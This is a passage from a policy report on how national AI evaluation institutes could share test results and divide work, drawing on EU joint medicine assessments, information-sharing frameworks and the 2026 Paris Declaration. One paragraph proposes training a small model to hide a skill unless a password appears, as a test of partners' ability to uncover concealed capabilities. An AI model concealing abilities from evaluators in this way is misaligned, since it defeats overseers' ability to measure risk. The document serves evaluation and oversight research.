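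Agencies later made more use of the reports on medicines. *Implementation of Joint Assessments* (Garrett, 2020) found that medicine reports that had been out for more than six months were used a median of 14.5 times each in national assessment procedures, up from 6.5 in the previous phase. For other technologies, the median fell from 6.5 to 4. Medicine reports had become more timely and relevant, while agencies often found that device reports didn't cover the topic they needed or that they didn't have enough staff to adapt the reports.

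Agencies used the reports on medicines more often, but mostly to support their own assessments. When they used a report on another technology, it replaced their own work in most cases, so those reports may have saved more effort per use.

*Joint Clinical Assessments* reported less favourable results because it looked for citations in national reports. For products other than cancer drugs, only 3 of 30 national bodies cited the joint report, and patients did not clearly get publicly funded access any sooner. This count is probably too low, since an agency can use a report without citing it. Garrett's figures, which relied on a feedback survey, may be too high.

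The agencies often had mundane reasons for not using the reports. According to Remap Consulting, they had to write in their national language, their rules required a particular report structure, or the joint report arrived at the wrong time. Only seven agencies reused the joint literature searches. The others did their own or asked the company for one.

The voluntary set-up caused problems too. Garrett, Imaz-Iglesia and Willemsen (2022), in *Building a model of health technology assessment cooperation*, found that it could be hard to put teams together and to know whether anyone would use the result. Staff also left towards the end of each funding period, when their contracts expired. The AI institutes could have the same problems, since their Network is voluntary and has no permanent staff.

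### What changed when joint assessment became law?

An EU regulation has applied since 12 January 2025 (Spony, 2026, *HTA Regulation*). It first covered cancer medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies. It expanded to some high-risk medical devices in June 2026, and will expand to medicines for rare diseases in 2028 and all other new medicines by 2030 (Malmenas, 2026, *Countdown to JCA*).

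Countries now submit their clinical questions at the start, and officials combine them into one scope, as pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice* explains. One country's agency then writes the report with help from another's while EU regulators are still considering the medicine. Rules adopted by the European Commission (2024) require a group representing all the member states to endorse the report within 30 days of the medicine's authorisation.

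Under EU guidance covered in Citeline's *HTA Regulation*, the report must describe the evidence without reaching a definitive conclusion or interfering with national decisions. Each country must consider the report and can't ask the company for the same evidence again. The country must also report how it used the assessment, as OHE's *One Europe, one assessment?* notes. But it can still decide that the medicine adds little value or costs too much.

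The regulation therefore deals with two of the old complaints, late reports and questions that didn't match national needs. It still leaves a need for translation. In August 2026, for example, Croatia's public health institute (HZJZ) published a translation of the first report's summary, *Prijevod sažetka izvješća o Zajedničkoj kliničkoj procjeni zemalja članica Europske unije* (2026).

That first report was on tovorafenib, a drug for a type of brain tumour in children. Work began on 27 March 2025, according to Walker in *European Commission releases details of first joint clinical assessments*. Ireland's agency led it with Germany's IQWiG, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). The Commission authorised the drug on 22 April 2026, and the countries endorsed the report on 30 April, well within the limit. It was not published until 9 June, according to the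 European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026).

By late June, 18 assessments had begun: 1 was complete, 3 had stopped early and 14 were under way. Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, adds that agencies from 15 countries had led or co-led an assessment. Two of the three assessments that stopped early did so because the companies' evidence fell short, according to Becaris Publishing. The sixth report, on an ovarian cancer treatment, had come out by 1 December, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias con el foco en medicamentos* (2026).

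It is too early to tell whether the regulation saves work. In Germany, G-BA, the committee that decides what public health insurance covers, included the joint report on tovorafenib in its own procedure (*Europäische Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln*). It still published a national benefit assessment of the drug that August (*Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln mit neuen Wirkstoffen nach § 35a SGB V*, 2026). IQWiG, which had co-written the joint report, separately assessed patient numbers and costs (*Tovorafenib (malignes Gliom)*, 2026).

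The regulation intended some of this national work, since the shared report never covered costs. It is unclear how much clinical work Germany avoided. In Italy, too, the joint report informs pricing decisions without binding them, according to Medici Oggi. The Commission has started evaluating the regulation, which may provide better evidence.

### Where AI evaluation is harder

AI evaluation differs from both cases in ways that affect how far one institute can rely on another.

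| | Metrology | Medicines | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What institutes assess | An object that stays almost constant | A product with an approved composition | A model that its developer can change |
| Effect of more effort | A smaller uncertainty | A more thorough reading of the same trials | Often a higher score |
| Agreed reference | A reference value for each comparison | A comparator for each question | None |
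| Evidence that the assessor is competent | Comparisons, peer review and a public register | A second agency and endorsement by the group | Some joint tests |

A developer can update a closed model or its safeguards after a test, and even an unchanged model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. A test result therefore applies only to a particular version in a particular set-up. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because two institutes can download identical files.

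Scores depend on how hard testers try. If one institute gets a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and another gets it to solve 60%, the model can solve at least 60%, provided the second institute's successes are genuine. Averaging the two scores would understate the danger. When two competent laboratories get different weights for the same object, the true weight is probably near both. A metrology-style reference value relies on this, so it could mislead governments about a model's hacking ability. It would work better for questions about typical use, where a higher score isn't automatically closer to the truth.

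The margins of error that institutes now publish don't account for this problem. In the 2024 pilot, the British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart, while their stated margins combine to only 0.5 points under the metrology formula. The margins evidently left out the effect of the institutes' different prompts, which was far larger than the uncertainty they included. A partner that saw only one of the scores would have trusted it far too much.

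**There is no agreed reference object.** An open-weight model could fill part of this gap if the institutes also agreed on the test procedure. Laboratories that measure the hardness of steel agree on a procedure because the result depends on the shape of the point pressed into the metal and the force used. An institute that got the expected score on a fixed model would have shown that its software worked.

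To test whether partners can find an ability nobody has told them about, one institute could train a small model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then give them the model without the password. Because the first institute would know what the skill was, it could check how well each partner brings out hidden abilities. Finding a planted skill wouldn't guarantee that a partner could find a real hidden ability, but it would be better evidence than a good reputation.

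Time is another difference. The tovorafenib assessment took about 13 months from start to endorsement. If an AI report took that long, open-weight models could already have caught up with the closed model it described.

### What does the July 2026 guidance settle?

The Network's guidance document covers part of what a shared test report would need. It recommends that evaluators score every model the same way and record any changes to the prompts.

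NAAIMES lists further details to document, including:

- the model's version and the company that ran it
- settings such as temperature, and how much reasoning the model could do before answering
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- how many times the model tried each task, and how the evaluators combined the attempts into a score
- the version of the test code, with full logs of both the model and any automated grader.

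How evaluators combine attempts can change a score as much as a real difference between models. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts. An institute that reports the average success rate will give 10%. One that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds will count it as solved about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw them side by side without an explanation might think the model had improved.

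NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators use separate questions for improving prompts and for the final score, to avoid tailoring the prompts too closely to the test. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. On a 40-task benchmark such as Cybench, that would leave only 8 to 12 tasks, so one lucky success could move the score by about 10 points. The advice is sound, but the institutes will need larger benchmarks to follow it and still get reliable scores.

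The guidance leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and help with harmful tasks, as well as tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also assumes evaluators are using existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build new ones.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. This is a smaller gap, because Europe's medicine agencies deliberately keep their joint reports descriptive too. The bigger gap is that NAAIMES wrote the guidance for outside evaluators and created no process for institutes to accept each other's work. An institute can follow every recommendation even if no partner has reviewed its tests or agreed to use the results.

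### One test report, two different decisions

Suppose the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute both want to know whether a new model can hack into company networks. The AI Office may have to decide whether the developer has broken the law, while the British institute has to advise ministers on how to prepare for attacks. They need to agree on the questions before testing starts, but they can disagree about what the results mean. The four parts of a medical question (population, intervention, comparison and outcome) carry over fairly well.

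| Part of the question | In a hacking test | What the AI Office might need | What the British institute might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who is using the model | Ordinary customers and likely misusers | A skilled attacker |
| Intervention | Which version, with which safeguards | The version on sale in the EU | The same model with safeguards off |
| Comparator | What the user could do without it | Other models on the EU market | The best open-weight model |
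| Outcome | What counts as success | A measure tied to the legal duty | How far into a network the model gets |

One set of tests can serve both bodies if it includes both versions of the model and records results for each task. An overall score would be much less useful, because neither body could pick out the results on the tasks that matter to its decision.

At a minimum, the report would have to:

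1. identify the exact model, its safeguards, the dates of the test and who ran the model
2. give the tasks, settings, scoring rules and individual results, with enough of the logs for a partner to check them
3. explain how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how much the score varied with the set-up, and what they left untested
4. state which changes to the model would make the results out of date.

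The AI Office could compare the findings with the developer's legal duties, while British ministers could use them to decide which hospitals and power companies should fix their systems first. The findings would not include a judgment on whether the model is safe, legal or fit for release.

The regulator would probably need stronger evidence than ministers, who can act on a worrying early result and change course later, because a company facing a fine will challenge the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid both within the test and outside it. If the institutes apply that standard to the main results and label early findings as provisional, the British institute can still warn ministers quickly, and the AI Office can wait for evidence it can defend. Both uses of the results also depend on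 what the developer has allowed the institutes to share.

The recipients would also need a reason to trust the testers. Copying the full metrology system would be excessive for ten members, but they could start with one capability, such as hacking. Each institute that wanted partners to rely on its hacking reports would take part in a regular comparison of test results on a fixed model, let two others review its methods, and publish the outcome. An institute that did badly could still send in reports, but partners would know to check them.

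Finally, the AI Office and the British institute should agree in advance on the report's deadline and format, since late reports and unsuitable formats deterred many medicine agencies. Each should also say afterwards how it used the report, as EU countries now must for medicines. Without this information, the Network's members can't tell whether a shared report replaced any national work.

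## What can institutes share, and with whom?

Institutes can safely publish most of what they know about testing AI models. They have to be more careful with the results of a particular test, because the details may belong to the developer or help an attacker. An institute that doesn't want to publish something can still share it with the rest of the Network, or with one trusted ally.

In November 2024 the Network's members committed to sharing research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to work out what that should mean in practice.

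### From management advice to model access

Advice on running an institute, such as how to organise a testing team, is the least sensitive information to share. By offering it, the British institute could satisfy some of the foreign interest that Reuters reported in April 2026 without revealing anything about a model. It could also tell partners which questions it plans to study, so that they can study others. Thurnherr warns that a shared strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

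Standards and software are nearly as safe to share. For example, the institutes could agree on what counts as an AI incident, including how much damage is required and when an AI system counts as having caused it. Britain has already released its Inspect software, and in 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook, which the members discussed in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute.

Test methods are harder to share, because instructions for getting a model to help with a cyberattack would be as useful to a criminal as to a partner institute.

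The risk of sharing test results depends on how detailed they are. An attacker would learn little from a model's score on a hacking test, but the logs may contain a working attack. If the model hasn't been released, competitors could learn something about the developer's next product even from the score.

Access to a model is the most sensitive thing an institute could share, and it can't do so without the developer's permission. Companies keep some secrets from the institutes. British researchers aren't told how companies train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so a leak at the British institute wouldn't expose those methods.

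### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr suggests that the British and American institutes ask two questions about any information that would be useful to share:

1. Could it include proprietary or otherwise sensitive information?
2. If it leaked, could it help others build more capable AI or create a national security risk?

If both answers are no, the information is what Thurnherr calls a "No Brainer", and the institute should share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should not share it with the Network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases fall in the "Gray Area", and the institute should decide them one by one.

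| Information | Thurnherr's group | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on running an institute, research plans | No Brainers | Little risk |
| Standards, incident definitions, testing software | No Brainers | Little risk |
| Detailed test methods, early research results | Gray Area | Could help someone bring out dangerous abilities |
| Test results, shared after release | Gray Area | Could upset the developer or guide attackers |
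| Test results, shared before release | High Trust | Could help competitors or rival states |
| Access to an unreleased model, or its files | High Trust | Theft and loss of the developer's trust |

Britain published Inspect, which was an easy case because it belongs to the British institute, contains no company's secrets, and would be of very little use to a criminal.

Suppose, however, that the British institute tested a model before release with its safeguards off, and found that it could break into software used by hospitals in many countries. The model is now on sale, and the institute wants to share the result with the Network. Thurnherr puts this kind of result in the Gray Area, but some parts of it are safer to share than others. The finding itself is probably safe to share, but the logs would show an attacker how to break in, and any description of the safeguards may be the developer's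 property. The framework therefore works better if the institute applies it to each part of a result separately. Thurnherr also recommends splitting the categories further.

The framework is weaker on the harm secrecy can do. Its two questions are about the risks of sharing, so an institute could answer them correctly and still leave foreign hospitals open to attack. In this example, the institute could instead tell every member which software to repair without explaining the attack. Thurnherr similarly suggests that a less detailed report of a security incident at an AI company might be safe to share.

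The point at which a model counts as released is also less clear than it was in 2025. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, so an institute in Japan that received test results the next day would have learned about a model it still couldn't use.

### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian institute starts from the opposite end. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argued that evaluators should be as open as possible by default and have a specific reason for anything they withhold. At a minimum, they should state:

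- what the test was for, and what kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and with what settings
- how uncertain the results are and where they may not apply
- any conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

The advice on uncertainty is easy to follow and changes how readers interpret a result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, but a minister who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that it was.

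The Canadian institute would withhold test questions that are dangerous in themselves, such as those with detailed answers about making weapons, and descriptions of successful jailbreaks, which would give attackers instructions. It would also withhold harmless questions that have to stay private so that developers can't train models on them. Evaluators can still explain how they wrote and checked the dangerous questions, and perhaps publish invented examples.

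How much to keep private for the third reason remains unsettled. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the problem substantially, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. But outsiders can't check withheld questions for faults, and the joint tests showed that faults are common. Another institute could do the checking instead.

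The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has proposed a more cautious rule for tests of biological risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also has three levels: the public, trusted expert networks, and private. It would widen access to information only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard, whereas the Canadian institute would share information unless there is a reason for secrecy. The results may be similar in biology, since the Canadian institute would also withhold the dangerous material. The two approaches would differ more if someone applied the Forum's rule to ordinary tests.

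Thurnherr and the Canadian institute disagree more directly about the Network. The Canadian institute says evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to trustworthy parties, such as the Network's members. Thurnherr would decide each case individually, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If, hypothetically, each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. The Canadian approach would be reasonable for methods that stop working once the developer fixes the weakness, but Thurnherr's caution seems better justified for lasting knowledge about biological weapons.

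### How flexible should a report template be?

After their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the Network's members agreed that report templates help others repeat a test. They also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. But according to the AI Security Institute, participants did not agree on how flexible a template should be, and they left open what information to share.

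The Canadian paper was one of several that members published in response. It points evaluators to a template from CAISI, but warns that a rigid format could encourage people to game it or hold back new methods. If a template lets evaluators skip any question, however, they may leave out the answer that explains why two scores differ.

A short set of required fields, with optional additions, would avoid most of these problems. Every evaluation has a purpose, a model version and a date, so there is little reason to make those fields optional. A test of an AI agent also needs a list of the agent's tools, but that field would be meaningless for a set of multiple-choice questions, so it could be optional.

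### What developers allow institutes to pass on

An institute may have useful information that it has no right to share. UK AISI wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access for security work, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If a company supplies such details in confidence, the institute needs the company's permission before passing them to counterparts in Canada or Kenya. Asking after the test is slow, and the company may refuse if the results are embarrassing.

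The testing institute and the company would do better to agree on sharing terms before the test. The agreement could specify which institutes may see the score, which may see the logs, and when the testing institute may publish. It should also let the testing institute warn other governments about an urgent danger without waiting for approval. The company might refuse that last term, but the institute would then at least know the limits of what it could do.

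Institutes also need to protect some information from developers. When an evaluator sends private test questions to a model on a company's servers, the company could record the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy.

Secrecy also has political drawbacks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the US government must keep some details of its model tests classified, but argues that secrecy lets people suspect that a company won approval through its political standing or that evaluators ignored a serious flaw. Even a brief public account of what the evaluators tested would make such suspicions easier to check.

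### Agreements between two countries

Two governments can often share more than ten can, because fewer people have to keep the information secret and the two may already exchange intelligence. Britain and the United States signed the most prominent bilateral agreement, a memorandum of understanding, on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) presents it as a partnership between the two countries' institutes.

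The US and UK institutes were to share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Ministers told Parliament that the memorandum would allow an "interoperable programme of work" (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The institutes also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). The November 2024 pilot, which also included Singapore, fits that description.

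The memorandum's formal status in 2026 is unclear. Both governments that signed it have left office, and both institutes have new names and missions. The cooperation has continued, however. The two institutes wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, which NAAIMES cites in its July 2026 guidance. Both have also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix security weaknesses. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, quotes one interviewee who calls the partnership "very robust" and links it to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

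The working relationship is probably strong, but the White House still restricted British access in autumn 2026. An agreement between institutes can make it easier for staff to share what they have, but it can't guarantee that they will have anything new.

Britain has since made a similar agreement with Australia. According to the UK government, under a memorandum announced in May 2026, the two institutes will share information on what the most advanced models can do, work together on evaluation practice, and exchange research findings. Australia could therefore learn about a British test that the rest of the Network never sees. But if most sensitive results are shared through such agreements, members without one will know much less than the others.

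A government may want to warn a rival it doesn't trust about a danger without sharing the test that revealed it. CEPA's interviewee, for example, could imagine warning China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée, the French presidency, calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands published it as the Paris Declaration.

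The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies:

- Anthropic
- Black Forest Labs
- Cohere
- Domyn
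- Hugging Face
- Microsoft
- Mistral AI
- OpenAI
- Synthesia.

The Canadian list had included a tenth, Sakana AI.

The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only four of the Network's ten members were on the Dutch list: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

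For the institutes, the most important promise is to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". The signatories also agreed to create a shared repository that anyone can read, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress test results, and protocols for red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave). Companies signed too, so "our evaluations" presumably includes their tests as well as governments'.

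The text of the promise doesn't define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide what to publish. It sets no deadline and names nobody to design the format or run the repository. It says the Network can help make methods and results more comparable and accessible, but gives it no specific task. Red-teaming protocols are also an awkward choice for a public repository, because the Canadian institute would withhold any that helped attackers.

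Developers promised to support independent evaluations of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. This promise gives institutes no new right to test models. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

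The section on warnings may prove as useful as the repository. The signatories support rapid alerts about serious incidents and want to agree on how to classify them, but so far they have agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Such alerts could address situations like the hospital example, where other countries need a warning sooner than they need a full report.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). A week after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration is meant to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology.

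| Network member | Paris, as of 10 November | San Francisco, as of 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No |
| European Union | No | No |
| France | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | Yes |

Japan and Britain can keep both promises if they publish harmless findings and protect dangerous ones. But they will need to agree with their partners on which findings are dangerous, or one institute may publish something that another has promised to protect.

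### What one shared record could contain

The institutes could act on the Paris promise by keeping a single record for each evaluation, with a public part and a restricted part. The design below combines the Canadian institute's advice with the details that NAAIMES recommends recording.

| Subject | Public part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, and the kind of user the test represents | Urgent warnings for particular governments |
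| Model | Version, provider, test dates, and whether safeguards were on | Non-public details of the safeguards |
| Test | What it measures, how evaluators checked it, and sample questions | Private questions and successful jailbreaks |
| Set-up | Settings, number of attempts, and an identifier for the exact code | The code itself, if it is sensitive |
| Results | Scores, margins of error and known faults | Results for each task, with logs of the model and the automated grader |
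| Independence | Who ran and paid for the test, and its ties to the developer | Confidential terms of access |
| Handling | What the institute withheld, and why | Who may read the record or pass it on, and when that changes |

The code identifier, known as a commit hash, is a string of characters that changes whenever the code does. An institute can publish the hash while keeping the code private. If a partner later receives the code, it can use the hash to check that this version produced the published score. NAAIMES also recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, so that a partner doesn't mistake an early failure for the result.

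The public part could go into the Paris repository. The institute that ran the test could keep the restricted part on its own computers and let approved partners read it there, which would be safer than sending copies to nine other institutes. It might let a partner see the results for each task but not the jailbreaks.

Before a model's release, the institute might have to restrict the whole record. It could agree with the developer to publish the public part on release day and to review the rest after a fixed period, perhaps six months. Some secrets would no longer matter by then, for instance if the developer had fixed the weakness.

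If a developer still refuses to let the institute publish a score, the record should at least show, once the model is released, that the test took place and what it covered. Other institutes would then know whom to ask before starting the same test.

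## How could unequal institutes divide the work?

Institutes with very different budgets and skills can all gain from dividing the work, even if one of them is better at everything. But the more they specialise, the more the others lose when one institute leaves, changes its mandate or can no longer access models. They can limit that loss by preparing a second institute for each critical task, though this uses some of the time that specialising saves.

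The members' budgets are unequal. CSIS put the British institute's budget in October 2024 at about £50 million a year, and most of the others' at around $10 million. The £100 million often quoted for the British institute was only its initial investment, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The government also promised to maintain the institute's annual funding until 2030.

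### Who does what now?

Adan and colleagues (2026) used the published accounts of the three joint tests to record each institute's role in each test. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the third test. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the other seven institutes' roles in it are unknown, which leaves 22 documented roles.

| Test | Led | Ran models without leading | Took part with no recorded model runs |
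|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Unknown | Unknown |
| February 2025 | Singapore, UK, Japan | Australia | Canada, Kenya, France, South Korea, EU AI Office, US |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | Canada, Kenya, Japan |

In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs.

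Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 tests. In February, Kenyan staff graded and analysed replies in Kiswahili. In July, they also wrote ten new tasks. France was the only other member to write new tasks without leading. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's rules.

Money can't be the whole explanation, since Canada is a rich country and its role was much like Kenya's. Japan co-led the February test and ran models, but in July it translated, graded and analysed, with no recorded runs. Since it had already shown it could run models, it probably chose the smaller role.

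Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. An institute has design authority if it decides what to test and how to score it. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An institute can have one without the other. Kenya helped with the design but did not control the infrastructure, while the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

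If a developer updates a model after the joint test ends, an institute that can run its own tasks can find out whether the model has become safer, but one that only wrote the tasks has to ask someone else.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with design authority but without full control of their infrastructure were at most partly independent. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The two most independent projects needed fairly little computing. A speech recognition project in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, and the other project used South African universities' own computers and some paid cloud services. Testing an AI agent would probably need much more computing than either.

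They propose that each participant in a joint test should:

- lead at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring
- get computing and access to the models directly
- have written terms that last for several years
- be free to publish separately, and to keep using the data and tools it helped to build.

They also want evaluators to check automated graders in every language. No Indian institute was there in July to help with Telugu and Hindi, two of the languages the graders handled worst.

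Direct access and the right to reuse tools seem well worth having. Giving every member something to lead would be harder, because a small institute may not have the staff, and the July test had only two strands for nine participants. It is more realistic for a member to lead a family of tasks within a strand. Kenya, for example, could have led the scoring of its own fraud tasks.

The study relies on published accounts, which don't show whether an institute chose its role. The division of work was efficient if Canada decided to spend its time on languages because others could run the models, but not if Kenya wanted to run models and had no computing power. Adan and colleagues warn that "not documented" means only that something is missing from the published accounts, and they plan to interview participants.

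### Why should a weaker institute specialise?

Suppose institute A needs 10 days for a cyber test and 20 for a language test, while institute B needs 60 and 30. A is faster at both, but it can still benefit from B's help because its time is limited. For each language test it does, A gives up two cyber tests, while B gives up only half of one. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in language tests.

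If each has 120 days, they can split their time evenly or specialise:

| | Cyber tests | Language tests |
|---|---|---|
| A, half its time on each | 6 | 3 |
| B, half its time on each | 1 | 2 |
| **Total without specialising** | **7** | **5** |
| A, mostly cyber tests | 10 | 1 |
| B, only language tests | 0 | 4 |
| **Total with specialising** | **10** | **5** |

The institutes get three more cyber tests from the same 240 days. The gain equals 30 days of A's work, so it would disappear if meetings and paperwork took A 30 days a year.

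B also has to receive A's results. If a developer forbids A from sharing them, B has given up its only cyber test for nothing. And B may be slow at cyber tests mainly because it has done so few. If A does all of them from now on, B will never get faster, which is the kind of dependence that worries Adan and colleagues.

No institute appears to have published how long its tests take, so the members can't yet do this calculation for themselves. They could start by recording staff days in the next joint test.

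### What have others proposed?

CSIS thought in 2024 that it was too early to give members fixed jobs. It suggested that, in the meantime, the American, British and Singaporean institutes take on more, while members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in more specialised ways. Australia soon did more than that, running its own tests in both 2025 exercises. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the country's national science agency, a university institute and two other organisations helped with the July test. A small institute can therefore borrow expertise at home, and any fixed list of jobs would need regular revision.

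Other proposals divide the work by subject. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that one institute could concentrate on understanding how models work internally and another on whether they help people acquire dangerous biological skills. Belfield thinks this might be more efficient than each institute spending a little on everything. *Safer together* likewise considers having some institutes specialise in responding to incidents and others in technical tests, but warns that relying on each other for critical safety work could be very damaging if political tensions ended the cooperation.

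In their 2024 paper on the Network, Adan, Guest and Araujo preferred working groups, each made up of the members with the most relevant expertise. Some would be permanent, while others would produce one thing, such as a new test, and then close. They also proposed three levels of membership:

- Core members would have established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares.
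- Associate members would be countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. They would join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote.
- Observers, such as companies, universities and other governments, would advise on particular projects.

The membership levels would let the Network grow without giving every newcomer access to sensitive material. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested that China could be an associate, or that Chinese research organisations could be observers. But an associate could do much of the work and still have no vote. CSIS wanted each member's influence to match its contribution, and would require new members to show a minimum level of expertise.

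The proposals also differ on who should run the secretariat. *Safer together* compares three options:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from country to country | No member dominates | Priorities shift and experience is lost |
| Stays in one country | Stability | Other members may suspect bias |
| Belongs to the UN, OECD or a similar body | Wider legitimacy, and fees that can reflect national income | Slow decisions, and companies may share less |

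Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a mix of permanent and rotating places, which combines the first two options. They expected the American and British institutes to hold permanent places, so under their plan the United States would have kept its place despite missing the July 2025 test. Under CSIS's rule, the United States would have lost influence, although CSIS expected the rule to favour American leadership. Britain's current coordinating role is closest to the second option, but without the staff.

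The Centre for Future Generations questioned whether the EU AI Office should do an institute's work. It noted in September 2024 that, more than 100 days after launching, the office still had no head for its safety unit, and suggested leaving the safety work to a new scientific body. The office has since run tests in the July 2025 exercise, which weakens the argument that it lacks capacity. Companies might still share more with a separate body, because it couldn't fine them.

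In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries signed a call, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, to explore a new international institution for the most advanced AI. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for a network of national institutes instead. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created a forum, FIRST, where the teams could share what they learned.

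Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop local expertise as computer emergency teams do, with common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. The comparison is good for incidents and open-weight models. It is weaker for unreleased models, because an emergency team can inspect its own country's networks, but an institute can't inspect a model that the developer won't provide. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

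Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against seeking pre-deployment access for the whole Network. Some members may have weaker computer security, companies may prefer to choose whom they deal with, and the Network has no way to pressure them. If they are right, only the few institutes with their own agreements will test unreleased models, however the members divide the other work.

### Four ways to divide the work

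Dividing the work by type of risk, as in the July 2025 test, lets each institute build a specialist team and suits members whose governments care about different dangers. But all the work on one risk can then depend on one government's interests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes in the British institute's mandate in its first 15 months, though the second mostly made the first official. If the other institutes had relied on Britain to test for bias, they would have had to start again in 2025.

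Dividing the work by language and region uses knowledge that a bigger budget can't easily replace. An institute can also cover languages that aren't official in its country, as Canada did with Cantonese and Farsi. The results matter even where the language isn't spoken, because an attacker who finds that a model's safeguards are weak in Kiswahili can translate a request into it.

One institute could also represent a whole region, as the EU AI Office does. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African institute and sets of tests for more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8% of the African states in its data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A shared institute would therefore be more realistic than dozens of national ones, but its members would have to agree on its priorities and fund it.

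A third way is to divide by stage, so that one institute writes the tasks, another runs the models, a third grades the answers and a fourth checks the analysis. Only the institute that runs the models needs expensive computing. The weakness is that a delay at any stage can hold up the whole test. If each institute has a 95% chance of finishing on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four do is about 81% (0.95⁴). If each institute ran a separate test instead, a delay at one wouldn't affect the other three.

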